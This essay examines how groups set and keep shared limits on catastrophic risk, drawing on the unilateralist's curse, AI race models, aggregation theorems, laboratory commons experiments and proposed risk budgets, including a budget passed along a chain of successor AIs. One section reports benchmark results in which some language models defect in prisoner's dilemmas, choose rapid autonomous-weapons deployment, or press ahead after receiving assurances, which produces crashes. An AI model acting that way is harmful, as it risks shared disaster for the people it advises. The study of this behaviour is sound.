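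In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission might produce a chain reaction of enormous power. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he concluded that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

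The same arithmetic applies to a joint limit on risk if each actor judges for itself whether it complies. Suppose the limit is one in a million, the true risk of a project is one in 100,000, and the actors' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Each actor then has a 16% chance of concluding that the project is within the limit. With ten actors, there is an 82% chance that at least one reaches that conclusion, so someone will probably break the limit even though all of them accept it and are trying to keep to it.

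The curse that lets one optimist start a harmful project also lets one pessimist block a good one that needs unanimous agreement. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. If a treaty to limit risk is worth +1 to the world and needs ten governments to ratify it, the chance that at least one honest government rejects it is again 82%.

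### Should actors defer to the group?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that actors in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this is slow, may not end the disagreement, and can be dangerous when the information itself could cause harm.

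Actors can also require a higher estimate of a project's value before launching it. If true values and estimation errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If a project's true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four actors launches it is 50% with a threshold of 0 and 9% with a threshold of 1.

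Actors can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these prevent the curse, holding a majority vote where they don't, and imagining the result of a vote where holding one is impossible. With five actors and a project worth −1, a majority vote cuts the chance of going ahead from 58% to 3%. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut it to 16%. Groups have managed this sort of restraint. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

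Who votes matters a lot. If only actors capable of the project take part, the vote leaves out the bystanders who share the risk. It may also leave out people who could have built the technology but thought it too dangerous to try, which makes a vote to go ahead more likely. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which four nations promise to obey a vote on geoengineering, while a fifth wants to vote but will proceed whatever the result. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude the fifth, which would stop it from influencing the others but not from going ahead.

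The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people often forget how naive the actors in the model are. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others probably have unfavourable evidence. A rational actor takes this into account. In one of the post's examples, fifteen people each have evidence that is right 75% of the time about whether publishing a paper would do good or harm, and both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. If everybody acts on their own evidence, a harmful paper comes out almost 99% of the time. In the rational equilibrium, someone with favourable evidence publishes only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a harmful paper comes out falls to 43%. If the fifteen people instead talk to one another and take a majority vote, the chance falls to 2%.

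Another objection is that unilateral action has often been good for the world. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that conformity, punishment and lack of funding already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall, and that under it Daniel Ellsberg seemingly should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. But past successes are weak evidence about gambles with ruin, because nobody would be around to record a failure. People could also survive the mistakes of most historical mavericks. Armstrong (2016) sensibly divides the cases in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*. A chemist with a promising but possibly harmful malaria drug should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the harm. The curse matters most for extreme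 risks, new technologies and poorly regulated areas, where there may be no later stage to catch a mistake.

### Why the most worried actor may race hardest

In the basic version of Tan's race, both players think their systems are equally safe, and the loss from ruin, D, cancels when a player compares leading with following. It stops cancelling if a player trusts itself more than its rival. Let deployment go well with probability q_own if the player leads and q_rival if the rival leads, and suppose the follower gets no share of the AGI's value, V. With a deployment cost of I, the player's expected payoffs are

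Lead: q_own × V − (1 − q_own)D − I

Follow: −(1 − q_rival)D

Leading is better than following by

q_own × V − I + D(q_own − q_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the value to the player of replacing the rival's risk with its own smaller risk.

A slight difference in trust can matter more than the value of the AGI itself. If deployment costs 1 and both players have a 50% chance of success, a player deploys once the AGI is worth 2. If the player thinks its rival has only a 49% chance, the threshold depends on D, the loss from ruin. When D is 10, the threshold falls to 1.8. When D is 100, avoiding the rival's extra risk is worth the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AGI worth nothing. When D is 1,000, it would deploy even if success brought a loss of up to 18. Among players who believe they have the same small advantage in safety, the one that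 fears ruin most has the strongest reason to deploy first.

If the cautious country thinks its own project is one percentage point safer than the bold country's, getting there first is worth an extra $100 trillion to it. If the bold country thought the same of its own project, getting there first would be worth only an extra $10 trillion to it. So the country that asked for the strictest limit may be the hardest to hold back once it expects the limit to fail.

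Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning, with each justifying speed by the belief that his own company is safer. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest. Tan treats the premium as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but it can arise even when no one is mistaken. If one player really is safer and its rival really will deploy, the world is better off when the safer player leads. The danger comes when both players believe they are the safer one and both cut short their safety research to get ahead.

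The premium also depends on being confident that the rival will deploy. Suppose an AGI is worth 50, D is 100, and a player gives itself a 55% chance of success and its rival 50%. Deploying has an expected value of −18.5. Waiting has an expected value of −50 if the rival is certain to deploy, and the expected loss shrinks in proportion to the chance that it does. Deploying is therefore better only if that chance is above 37%. The threshold rises to 85% if D is 1,000, and approaches 90% as D grows further. A very worried actor should therefore race only if it is nearly sure that its rival will deploy. A joint limit can remove the reason to race, but only if each side believes the other will keep to it.

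### Can a group combine its values and beliefs?

Instead of bargaining, the parties might ask a neutral body to set the limit by combining their opinions. If everyone agrees on the probabilities, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives a partial answer. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its assumptions. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group. The group is indifferent between two options if all its members are, and it prefers one option if at least one member prefers it and the rest are indifferent or agree. These assumptions imply that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

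W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The weights are positive, but the theorem doesn't determine their values. In the two-country example, counting each country's dollars equally gives a best joint limit of about 1 in 3,000. If the bold country has nine times the weight of the cautious one, the best limit is about 1 in 360, and if the cautious country has nine times the weight, it is about 1 in 8,300. So the neutral body can use the theorem to find the form its answer should take, but the countries can still disagree about the weights. Discounting the future at different rates may cause a further problem. Mongin and Pivato note that Jackson and Yariv proved an impossibility theorem for that case, similar to the one for differing beliefs.

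When beliefs differ too, experts could combine the parties' risk estimates while politicians combine the parties' values. Kent's proposal for physics experiments divides the work in a similar way. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, required the group under such a plan to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if another would be better in every member's own estimation. They proved that the only procedures that always meet both requirements take the group's beliefs from a single member, a dictator. So a neutral body that takes everyone's estimates into account will sometimes have to overrule a unanimous preference.

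This is less bad than it sounds, because some unanimous preferences don't deserve much respect. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85%, a duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.1, to each of them, so both want to fight. But they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −5, for a total of −4, so if each has an even chance, a duel is worth −2 to each.

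Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on an action for incompatible reasons. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end the country's traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that because these reasons conflict, the shared preference gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, though it gives no reason to refuse either.

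Developers could agree to loosen a joint limit just as the duellists agree to fight. If each is 85% sure of winning the race that follows, all of them may vote for a risk that none would accept if it judged its chances realistically. Agreement on a strict limit can also be spurious. Two countries might both sign because each expects the inspectors to stop only the other. The limit could still be a good one, but whichever country turns out to be wrong will have a reason to leave.

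Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a group should respect unanimity only for choices where everyone agrees on how probable each outcome is. The group can then use a weighted sum of its members' values and a weighted average of their beliefs. To set a joint limit, the actors would use a weighted average of their estimates of the risk.

But averaging can fail badly when the parties know different things. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three possible states of the world, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Suppose a system is dangerous only in the middle one. One laboratory's tests rule out the third state, and another's rule out the first. Each laboratory now puts the probability of danger at about 4%, so the average is also about 4%. But together their tests leave only the middle state, so the system is certainly dangerous. A body that sets limits on risk therefore needs the evidence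 behind the estimates, which rivals may be unwilling to share.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can rank gambles by expected utility and also update its beliefs consistently if it adds up values but combines beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities. In the example of the two laboratories, this gives the right answer, because multiplication removes any state that either laboratory has ruled out. The choice of method can also decide whether a project meets a risk limit. If one expert puts the risk of ruin at 1 in 100 and another at one in a million, their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, and their geometric average is about 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the project fails by the first method and passes by the second. Geometric averaging also gives a lot of power to anyone who is overconfident. If one party insists that the risk is exactly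 zero, and the others think ruin is possible but not certain, the group's estimate is zero too.

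## What happens in experiments where a group can destroy what it shares?

The race models predict that self-interested players will often take a shared risk that leaves all of them worse off. Economists and psychologists have put people in similar situations in the laboratory, with modest sums of money at stake.

### Resources that heavy use can destroy

In Walker and Gardner's *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (1992), groups earned money from a shared resource over repeated rounds. The more a group took in total, the more likely the resource was to collapse for good. When the equilibrium carried a real risk of collapse, every group destroyed the resource, most did so quickly, and all lost a large part of what they could have earned.

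In another version, the resource was safe as long as the group's total use stayed below a limit. Staying below the limit was also an equilibrium, and it earned close to the maximum. Groups still did not settle below the limit. This is the more worrying result, because a player who expected the others to stay below it had no selfish reason to push the total over. The groups were not especially large either, since only eight people had access to the resource (Gardner, Moore and Walker, 1997, *Governing a Groundwater Commons*).

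Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and again saw rapid destruction when players could not communicate. When they let five groups talk face to face, three stayed in the safe zone and two quickly destroyed the resource. Success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged in the discussion. With only five groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the experiment shows that talking can help but gives little idea of how often.

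### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested a version of the problem in which players had to pay for safety. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each probability.

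| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money if everyone pays a fair share | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Half of the groups failed even when failure carried a 90% chance of losing everything, though they missed the target only narrowly. When the chance was 10%, refusing to pay was the better choice for everyone. Members of a group that paid nothing could expect €36 each, compared with €20 each in a group that met the target.

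### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students in that game knew that €120 would keep them safe, but people rarely know how much caution a dangerous technology requires. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed if uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail if it was above it.

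*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises the results of an experiment in which groups of ten played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip bought by anyone in the group, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. The threshold was either exactly 150 or equally likely to be anywhere within a range centred on 150. Ten groups played each version.

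The prices determine where the dividing line falls. If the threshold lies somewhere between 145 and 155, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This is worth €1.50 to the buyer, or €1.55 with the €0.05 payment, which is more than an expensive chip's price. If the range is 140 to 160, each chip lowers the chance by only 5 points and is worth €0.80 with the payment, which is less than that price.

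| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

A chip that is worth €0.80 to its buyer is worth €8 to the ten players together, so it is well worth buying for the group. But because of the uncertainty, each chip reduces the risk too little to be worth buying for any single player. Where an extra chip was worth buying for an individual, most groups still failed, probably because each player also had to trust the other nine to buy enough.

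Real actors may not even know the probabilities. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made groups do worse, especially when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Actors usually face this kind of uncertainty with new technologies, where experts can disagree about the risk of ruin by several orders of magnitude.

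Better science might help by narrowing the uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six, using a version of the Milinski game in which each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132. The wider warning made no reliable difference. The narrower one increased cooperation and seemed to make catastrophe less likely, but that reduction was not statistically reliable.

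The players' incentives may explain why even a precise warning is not enough. Suppose all six players care only about their own expected money and each contributes the same amount. With no warning, they contribute a total of about $11 at equilibrium, which leaves a 95% chance of catastrophe. After the wider warning, the total in the most cautious equilibrium is about $99, and the chance of catastrophe is 79%. After the narrower warning, that total is about $125, and the chance is still 31%.

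### A choice between caution and danger

In *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (2019), Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues studied a game that is closer to deciding how far to push a dangerous technology. Three players each claim a share of a resource without knowing whether it contains 18 units or 24. If their claims add up to more than it contains, they all get nothing. They are always safe if each claims 6, but if each claims 8, they get more when the resource contains 24 units and nothing when it contains 18. Both sets of claims can be equilibria, which Bochet and colleagues call cautious and dangerous.

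The 216 participants, in Bern and Abu Dhabi, each played ten rounds with changing partners. They were paid for three rounds chosen at random and took home about $30 on average. The table groups the results by the chance that the resource was small, which is the risk a group took by claiming 24.

| Risk in claiming 24 | Cautious equilibrium | Dangerous equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 5% | 30% |
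| 50% | 37.5% | 11.7% | 50.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 18.3% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 79.1% | 20.9% |

Break-even risks explain much of this pattern. If all three players move from 6 to 8, each stands to gain 2 and lose 6, so the group breaks even at a risk of 25%. But a player who expects the others to claim 6 each can claim 12 alone, which means gaining 6 or losing 6 and breaking even at 50%. At a risk of 30%, gambling is therefore a bad bet for the group but a good one for a player who gambles alone, unless that player is quite averse to risk. Groups did worst at this level of risk. Only one in ten was cautious, and almost three quarters failed to coordinate on either equilibrium. Some groups claimed more than 24 in total and were certain to get nothing.

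A standard test of risk aversion did not predict whether participants would play the cautious or the dangerous strategy. Players' expectations of what others will do can matter more than their own willingness to take risks.

The bottom row of the table comes closest to the small risks that people accept with new technologies. At a 1% risk of losing everything, no group settled on the cautious equilibrium in 120 rounds of play. They were right in terms of expected value, since claiming 8 at a 1% risk yields 7.92 on average, well above the safe 6.

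### How far do small losses resemble ruin?

That gamble was reasonable because players lost only a single round to a collapse and started the next with a full resource. If a collapse had ended the game for good, always claiming 8 at a 1% risk would still have been the better plan over ten rounds, with an expected total of about 76 against 60 for always claiming 6. Over a hundred rounds, the expected totals would have been about 502 and 600, and the cautious plan comes out ahead in games of sixty rounds or more. The gamble that made sense in the laboratory would therefore be a mistake for anyone who could lose enough future rounds.

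The size of the loss differs too. In the Milinski game, players can each pay €20 and keep €20, or all pay nothing and risk losing €40 each, so the break-even risk is 50%. In the LessWrong question, the actors regard ruin as hundreds of times worse than their private gain is good. Students' willingness to ignore a 10% chance of losing €40 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they would accept a 10% chance of dying.

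Larger losses could reverse some of the results. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, an expensive chip was worth only €0.20 to its buyer because the penalty was €15. If the penalty had been more than €95, the chip would have been worth buying. Fear of ruin should therefore make real actors more careful than these volunteers if each actor noticeably affects the total risk, but it won't help much if each contributes only one in a billion.

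Other differences suggest that the laboratory results are too optimistic. Bochet and colleagues warn that ten rounds may have been too little practice for players to solve their coordination problem. Actors who risk destroying the world cannot practise by failing and trying again. The groups in the experiments were also small and knew the rules, and most knew the exact odds. Everyone who could lose money in these games had a say in what the group did, unlike most of the people endangered by a risk of destroying the world.

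Some of these criticisms don't apply to Walker and Gardner's experiment, because groups destroyed the resource even though its destruction was permanent. But the participants lost only some of their earnings. The experiments are much better evidence about what makes cooperation easier or harder than about how much risk people would accept if their lives depended on it.

### Do talking and punishment help?

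Promises often work even when nobody can enforce them, although standard theory gives them little weight. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer set the first three of ten rounds so that three players contributed the maximum and three contributed nothing. When players then made their own choices, groups tended to continue this unequal pattern. Groups were much more likely to avoid catastrophe when players could announce how much they intended to give, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* likewise found that groups did better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

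Talk is less effective when players don't know the threshold for disaster. If they know it, their pledges and payments match what they say the group should do. When it is uncertain, Hurlstone and colleagues report, players pledge less than they propose and then pay less than they pledged. Countries could easily fall short of barely binding promises in an AI treaty in the same way, since no one knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous.

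Group size is another obstacle. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2013) found in *Communication and Output Sharing in Common Pool Resource Environments* that communication did not improve efficiency in groups of 12. Communication also mainly affects people who are already willing to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could express their feelings and expectations about the game got better results, and those inclined to help persisted longer after a poor start, but free riders were unaffected. If one free rider can cause ruin alone, communication could lose most of its benefit.

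Punishment could in principle deter the free riders. In other shared-resource experiments, players who can pay to reduce one another's earnings often do so, and cooperation improves. But these penalties come after somebody has taken too much, while the group and its resource still exist. To prevent ruin, a group would have to punish members for taking the risk, so it would need to see how much risk each member is taking.

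### Do language models cooperate better?

Companies and governments increasingly ask AI systems for advice, and may let them negotiate or act for their users. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models behave in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. A language model wrote the scenarios from suitable entries in a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks, giving each the structure of one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them quickly.

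Each model played both sides. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the pair of choices produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | Problem it represents | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 92% | 36% |
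| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best but risky if the other side holds back | 57% | 85% | 20% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to agree but prefer different options | 47% | 68% | 23% |
| Coordination | Both only need to choose the same option | 80% | 92% | 50% |
| No conflict | The same choice is best for everyone | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Across all the scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. They did much better in the game of chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the finding by Abraham and colleagues that a large enough shared loss can make restraint worthwhile. But the models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself in 98% of scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro in 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The more cooperative models also look better when they play copies of themselves. When different models played one another, the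 success rate was 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

Much of the cooperation seems to depend on how a problem is described. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often on average. When the models saw only the payoffs, they picked the selfish equilibrium in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that asked a model to compare expected payoffs might therefore get more reckless advice than if it described the same situation in words.

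These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The results give no good basis for predicting how the newer models would behave, because the more capable models in the test were not consistently more cooperative. GPT-4o reached the best joint outcome in 76% of scenarios, and the more recent GPT-5.2 did so in 63%. The scenarios also assign a fixed payoff between −10 and 10 to each pair of choices, so they measure willingness to cooperate and don't test whether a model would accept a 1/1000 chance of ruin.

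Cobben and colleagues also tried five remedies on six of the models by adding text to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the success rate from 62% to about 93%. Some of this gain may only reflect models following advice, and a real mediator would have to earn the trust that was written into the scenarios. Messages, side payments and contracts with penalties also improved the average result, while contracts without penalties raised it by only 3 points.

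In chicken, though, messages and contracts without penalties led to more crashes. Both sides refused to give way in 6% of games without either, 26% with messages, and 38% with contracts. When a model received an assurance that its opponent would give way, it often pressed ahead, and because its opponent had received the same assurance, they crashed.

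## Could a shared risk budget keep the total down?

Groups in the laboratory often destroyed what they shared because each member decided separately how much risk to take. With a risk budget, the group would set the total first. *Risk Contracts*, the 2016 post behind the LessWrong discussion, proposes a budget like this for the whole world, modeled on carbon trading. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world, as long as they held enough allowance to cover the risk. The author called this a "crackpot idea" in the subtitle, wrote the post in about 35 minutes, and meant the rules only as examples.

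### The rules and the totals they imply

Everyone who signs a risk contract agrees to the following:

- You start with an allowance of 5 × 10^-12, or one chance in 200 billion of destroying the world, and do everything in your power to keep the balance from falling below zero.
- For every act, or set of correlated acts, you subtract the probability that it destroys the world.
- You may transfer allowance to someone else, but you first pay from your own balance for the chance that the recipient will break the contract. If you can't afford this on a conservative estimate, you refuse the deal.
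- You count any breach of a contract as if it had actually destroyed the world.
- When you create a new intelligent agent, you give it part of your own allowance, under the same rules.

Across the roughly 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the starting allowance adds up to a 3.7% chance of destroying the world. That is about 12,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. In the comments, the author suggested 10^-15 per person instead, for a total of about 7 in a million. The two totals differ by a factor of 5,000, and the author did not derive either.

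If a thousand people each want to take a 1/1000 gamble, even the looser total would allow only 37 of them to do so, and after that nobody on Earth could take any further risk. The stricter total would not allow any of these gambles.

The rule about new agents keeps the total from growing. If each of the roughly 140 million babies born every year received a new allowance of 5 × 10^-12, the total would rise by 0.07 percentage points a year, or 7 points a century. Under the rules, parents would presumably have to share their own allowances with their children.

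The rules for transfers are so strict that people could hardly trade. Suppose a seller thinks the buyer has a one in a million chance of cheating. Because the rules count any breach as ruin, the sale uses one in a million of the seller's risk allowance, which is 200,000 times the starting amount. Nobody knows another person well enough to put the chance of cheating below one in 200 billion. A milder rule could count only the ruin that a breach might cause. If one breach in a million would end the world, the same sale would use 10^-12, or a fifth of the starting allowance.

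### A chain of AIs

The author thought the contracts were better suited to AI, because someone who builds an AI has some control over whether it keeps a contract. Suppose an AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. The author assumed that each unit of safety work halves the risk that a successor goes wrong, and that no AI in the chain expects to be the last. Each AI then faces the same problem as the one before it on a smaller scale, so it passes on the same fraction of its allowance.

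Suppose each AI uses half of its allowance for the chance that its successor goes wrong and passes on the other half. The first successor may have at most a 1 in 400 billion chance of going wrong, the second 1 in 800 billion, and so on. If a successor would be certain to go wrong without any safety work, the first needs 39 units of work, the second 40 and the third 41. Ten successors need 435 units in total, and a hundred need 8,850. Each successor needs one more unit than the one before, so over many successors the total grows roughly with the square of their number.

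Even the first successor could take years of safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger AI. In its illustrative scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months when the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety. At that rate, 39 halvings would take more than nine years.

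The quadratic growth comes from passing on a fixed fraction of the allowance each time, but there are other ways to make an allowance last forever. The chain could use half of the original allowance on the first successor, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third, and 1/(k(k + 1)) on the kth. These fractions never add up to more than one, and they shrink much more slowly than under the fixed-fraction rule, so a hundred successors would need only a little over half as much work.

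The assumption that another unit of work always halves the risk is more doubtful. If there is a one in a million chance of a flaw that no amount of checking would find, even the first successor in the chain would carry more risk than the budget allows.

### Can anyone show that a risk is this small?

The critic in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that risks of one in a trillion, unlike carbon emissions, are not easy to measure. Risks from conflict are especially hard to measure because nobody can calculate whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world slightly more or less likely.

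The author replied that an upper bound is enough. The author believed that rocket designers estimate how often components fail and use those estimates to decide how many duplicates to install. Suppose an automatic check of an AI's code misses a dangerous error one time in 1,000. Four independent checks would all miss it one time in a trillion, which is within the starting allowance. But if the four checks have a one in a million chance of sharing a blind spot, the risk of missing the error is about one in a million, and a fifth check of the same kind won't help.

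Another commenter made a similar objection about causes that no model includes. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two future Nobel laureates among its partners, measured its risks with sophisticated formulas and collapsed in 1998. The commenter argued that calculating a risk can lead people to take more of it, because they reduce the risks in their model and add risks outside it. Someone else suggested that reinsurers already have to allow for unknown dangers and might know how to price them. The author replied that designers still need some guide, and that any calculation would be better than the present taboo on discussing acceptable risks of extinction.

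That is a fair defence of calculating risks, but not of allowances this small. For any act that might plausibly destroy the world, the chance that the safety argument is flawed is far larger than 5 × 10^-12, so the contract amounts to a ban. A budget is more practical for a few large actors than for billions of people. If ten laboratories share a total risk of 1/1000, each gets about 1/10,000, which a good safety analysis might support. Space agencies have divided the total allowed risk of contaminating Mars in roughly this way.

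### Who sets the total, and why would anyone obey it?

The critic also asked where the starting number comes from. Somebody has to choose it, presumably by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and in that case people could judge each act that way directly and do without a budget. The author replied that the people who set up the system would choose the number arbitrarily.

A better reply is that a group that sets a limit on total risk can count everyone's losses, not only the actor's. Its members may struggle to agree on a number, but the limit doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. If the ideal limit were one in a million, a limit ten times too high would still be far safer than the 63% risk from a thousand people who each follow their own judgement.

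The critic then asked why an actor that doesn't care much about humanity's survival would stick to its budget. The author hoped that the people who build AI would put survival above all else and pass that priority on to their systems. But the contracts alone wouldn't stop the thousand gamblers in the author's own example, so someone else would have to enforce the limits.

### Charging for risk so that the sums come out right

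The critic's best technical point was that subtraction gives different results depending on how people group their acts. In the roulette example, seven pulls use up much less of an actor's allowance when counted as one act than as seven, so the actor could fit more gambles into it by combining them.

Logarithms solve this. For an act with a probability p of ruin, the actor pays

−ln(1 − p)

Chances of survival multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so these charges can be added. If they total H, the combined risk is 1 − e^(−H). Gan uses the same relation for dangers that accumulate month by month.

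| Gamble | Cost by subtraction | Cost by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One pull of the trigger | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| Seven pulls, charged separately | 1.167 | 1.276 |
| Seven pulls, charged as one act | 0.721 | 1.276 |
| A thousand 1/1000 gambles, charged separately | 1.000 | 1.0005 |
| A thousand 1/1000 gambles, charged as one act | 0.632 | 1.0005 |

A total of 1.276 converts back to a 72% risk, and 1.0005 to 63%. For one 1/1000 gamble, subtracting the probability itself gives nearly the same result as using logarithms, differing by only one part in 2,000. The choice matters more for large risks. Subtracting probabilities would let an actor with a large enough allowance accept certain ruin, because it would use up only 1 unit, whereas with logarithms it would use up an infinite amount and no allowance would cover it.

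The same method works for risks that share a cause, if p is the probability of ruin given that the world has survived everything so far. In the earlier example of an experiment with a 10% chance of being dangerous at all, the first run uses 0.001 of the budget and, after a hundred safe runs, the next one uses 0.0004. A thousand runs use about 0.105 in total, which converts back to the correct combined risk of 10%. This is more precise than the post's rule, which subtracts each risk in full unless the correlation is very high. But it rewards laboratories for letting others go first, so splitting the total equally may be fairer.

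### Does survival restore the allowance?

Correct arithmetic doesn't settle whether a player who survives should get the allowance back. The critic believed the player should, but the author refused, arguing that an act uses up allowance according to the share of possible futures it ruins, and that survival doesn't change that share.

A stronger reason to refuse is that the group's plan already assumed survival. The total covers a series of gambles, and the group can reach the later ones only if it survives the earlier ones, so surviving gives it no reason to change the plan. If players of Russian roulette got their allowance back after every empty chamber, a cap of 17% would let them pull the trigger forever.

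The group might have good reasons to raise its total later, such as an unforeseen opportunity. A safe result can also show that an experiment is less dangerous than people feared, but the charge for the next run already reflects that.

### A cap on all future risk or a cap per period

Restoring the allowance at regular intervals turns a cap on total risk into a much weaker cap on risk per period. Toby Ord wanted a cap on the total. In a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, he argues that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future". If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%, however long the future lasted. Each century would use a tenth of the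 remaining budget and leave the rest for later centuries, much like an AI in the chain. A constant risk can also be safe enough if it is tiny and the future is finite. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

No generation can make later ones keep to such a plan. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. Suppose the target is one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. A hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average back to the target. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from ruin and has little power to monitor or punish its descendants, so each is tempted to take more than its share of the risk.

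Caps on risk per period are easier to enforce because inspectors can check each period as it comes. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the existential risk that each AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. But three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined risk of 40% in 17 months and 66% in three years. Six companies would reach 64% in 17 months. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities, but this also limits only one developer, so the total still depends on the number of developers.

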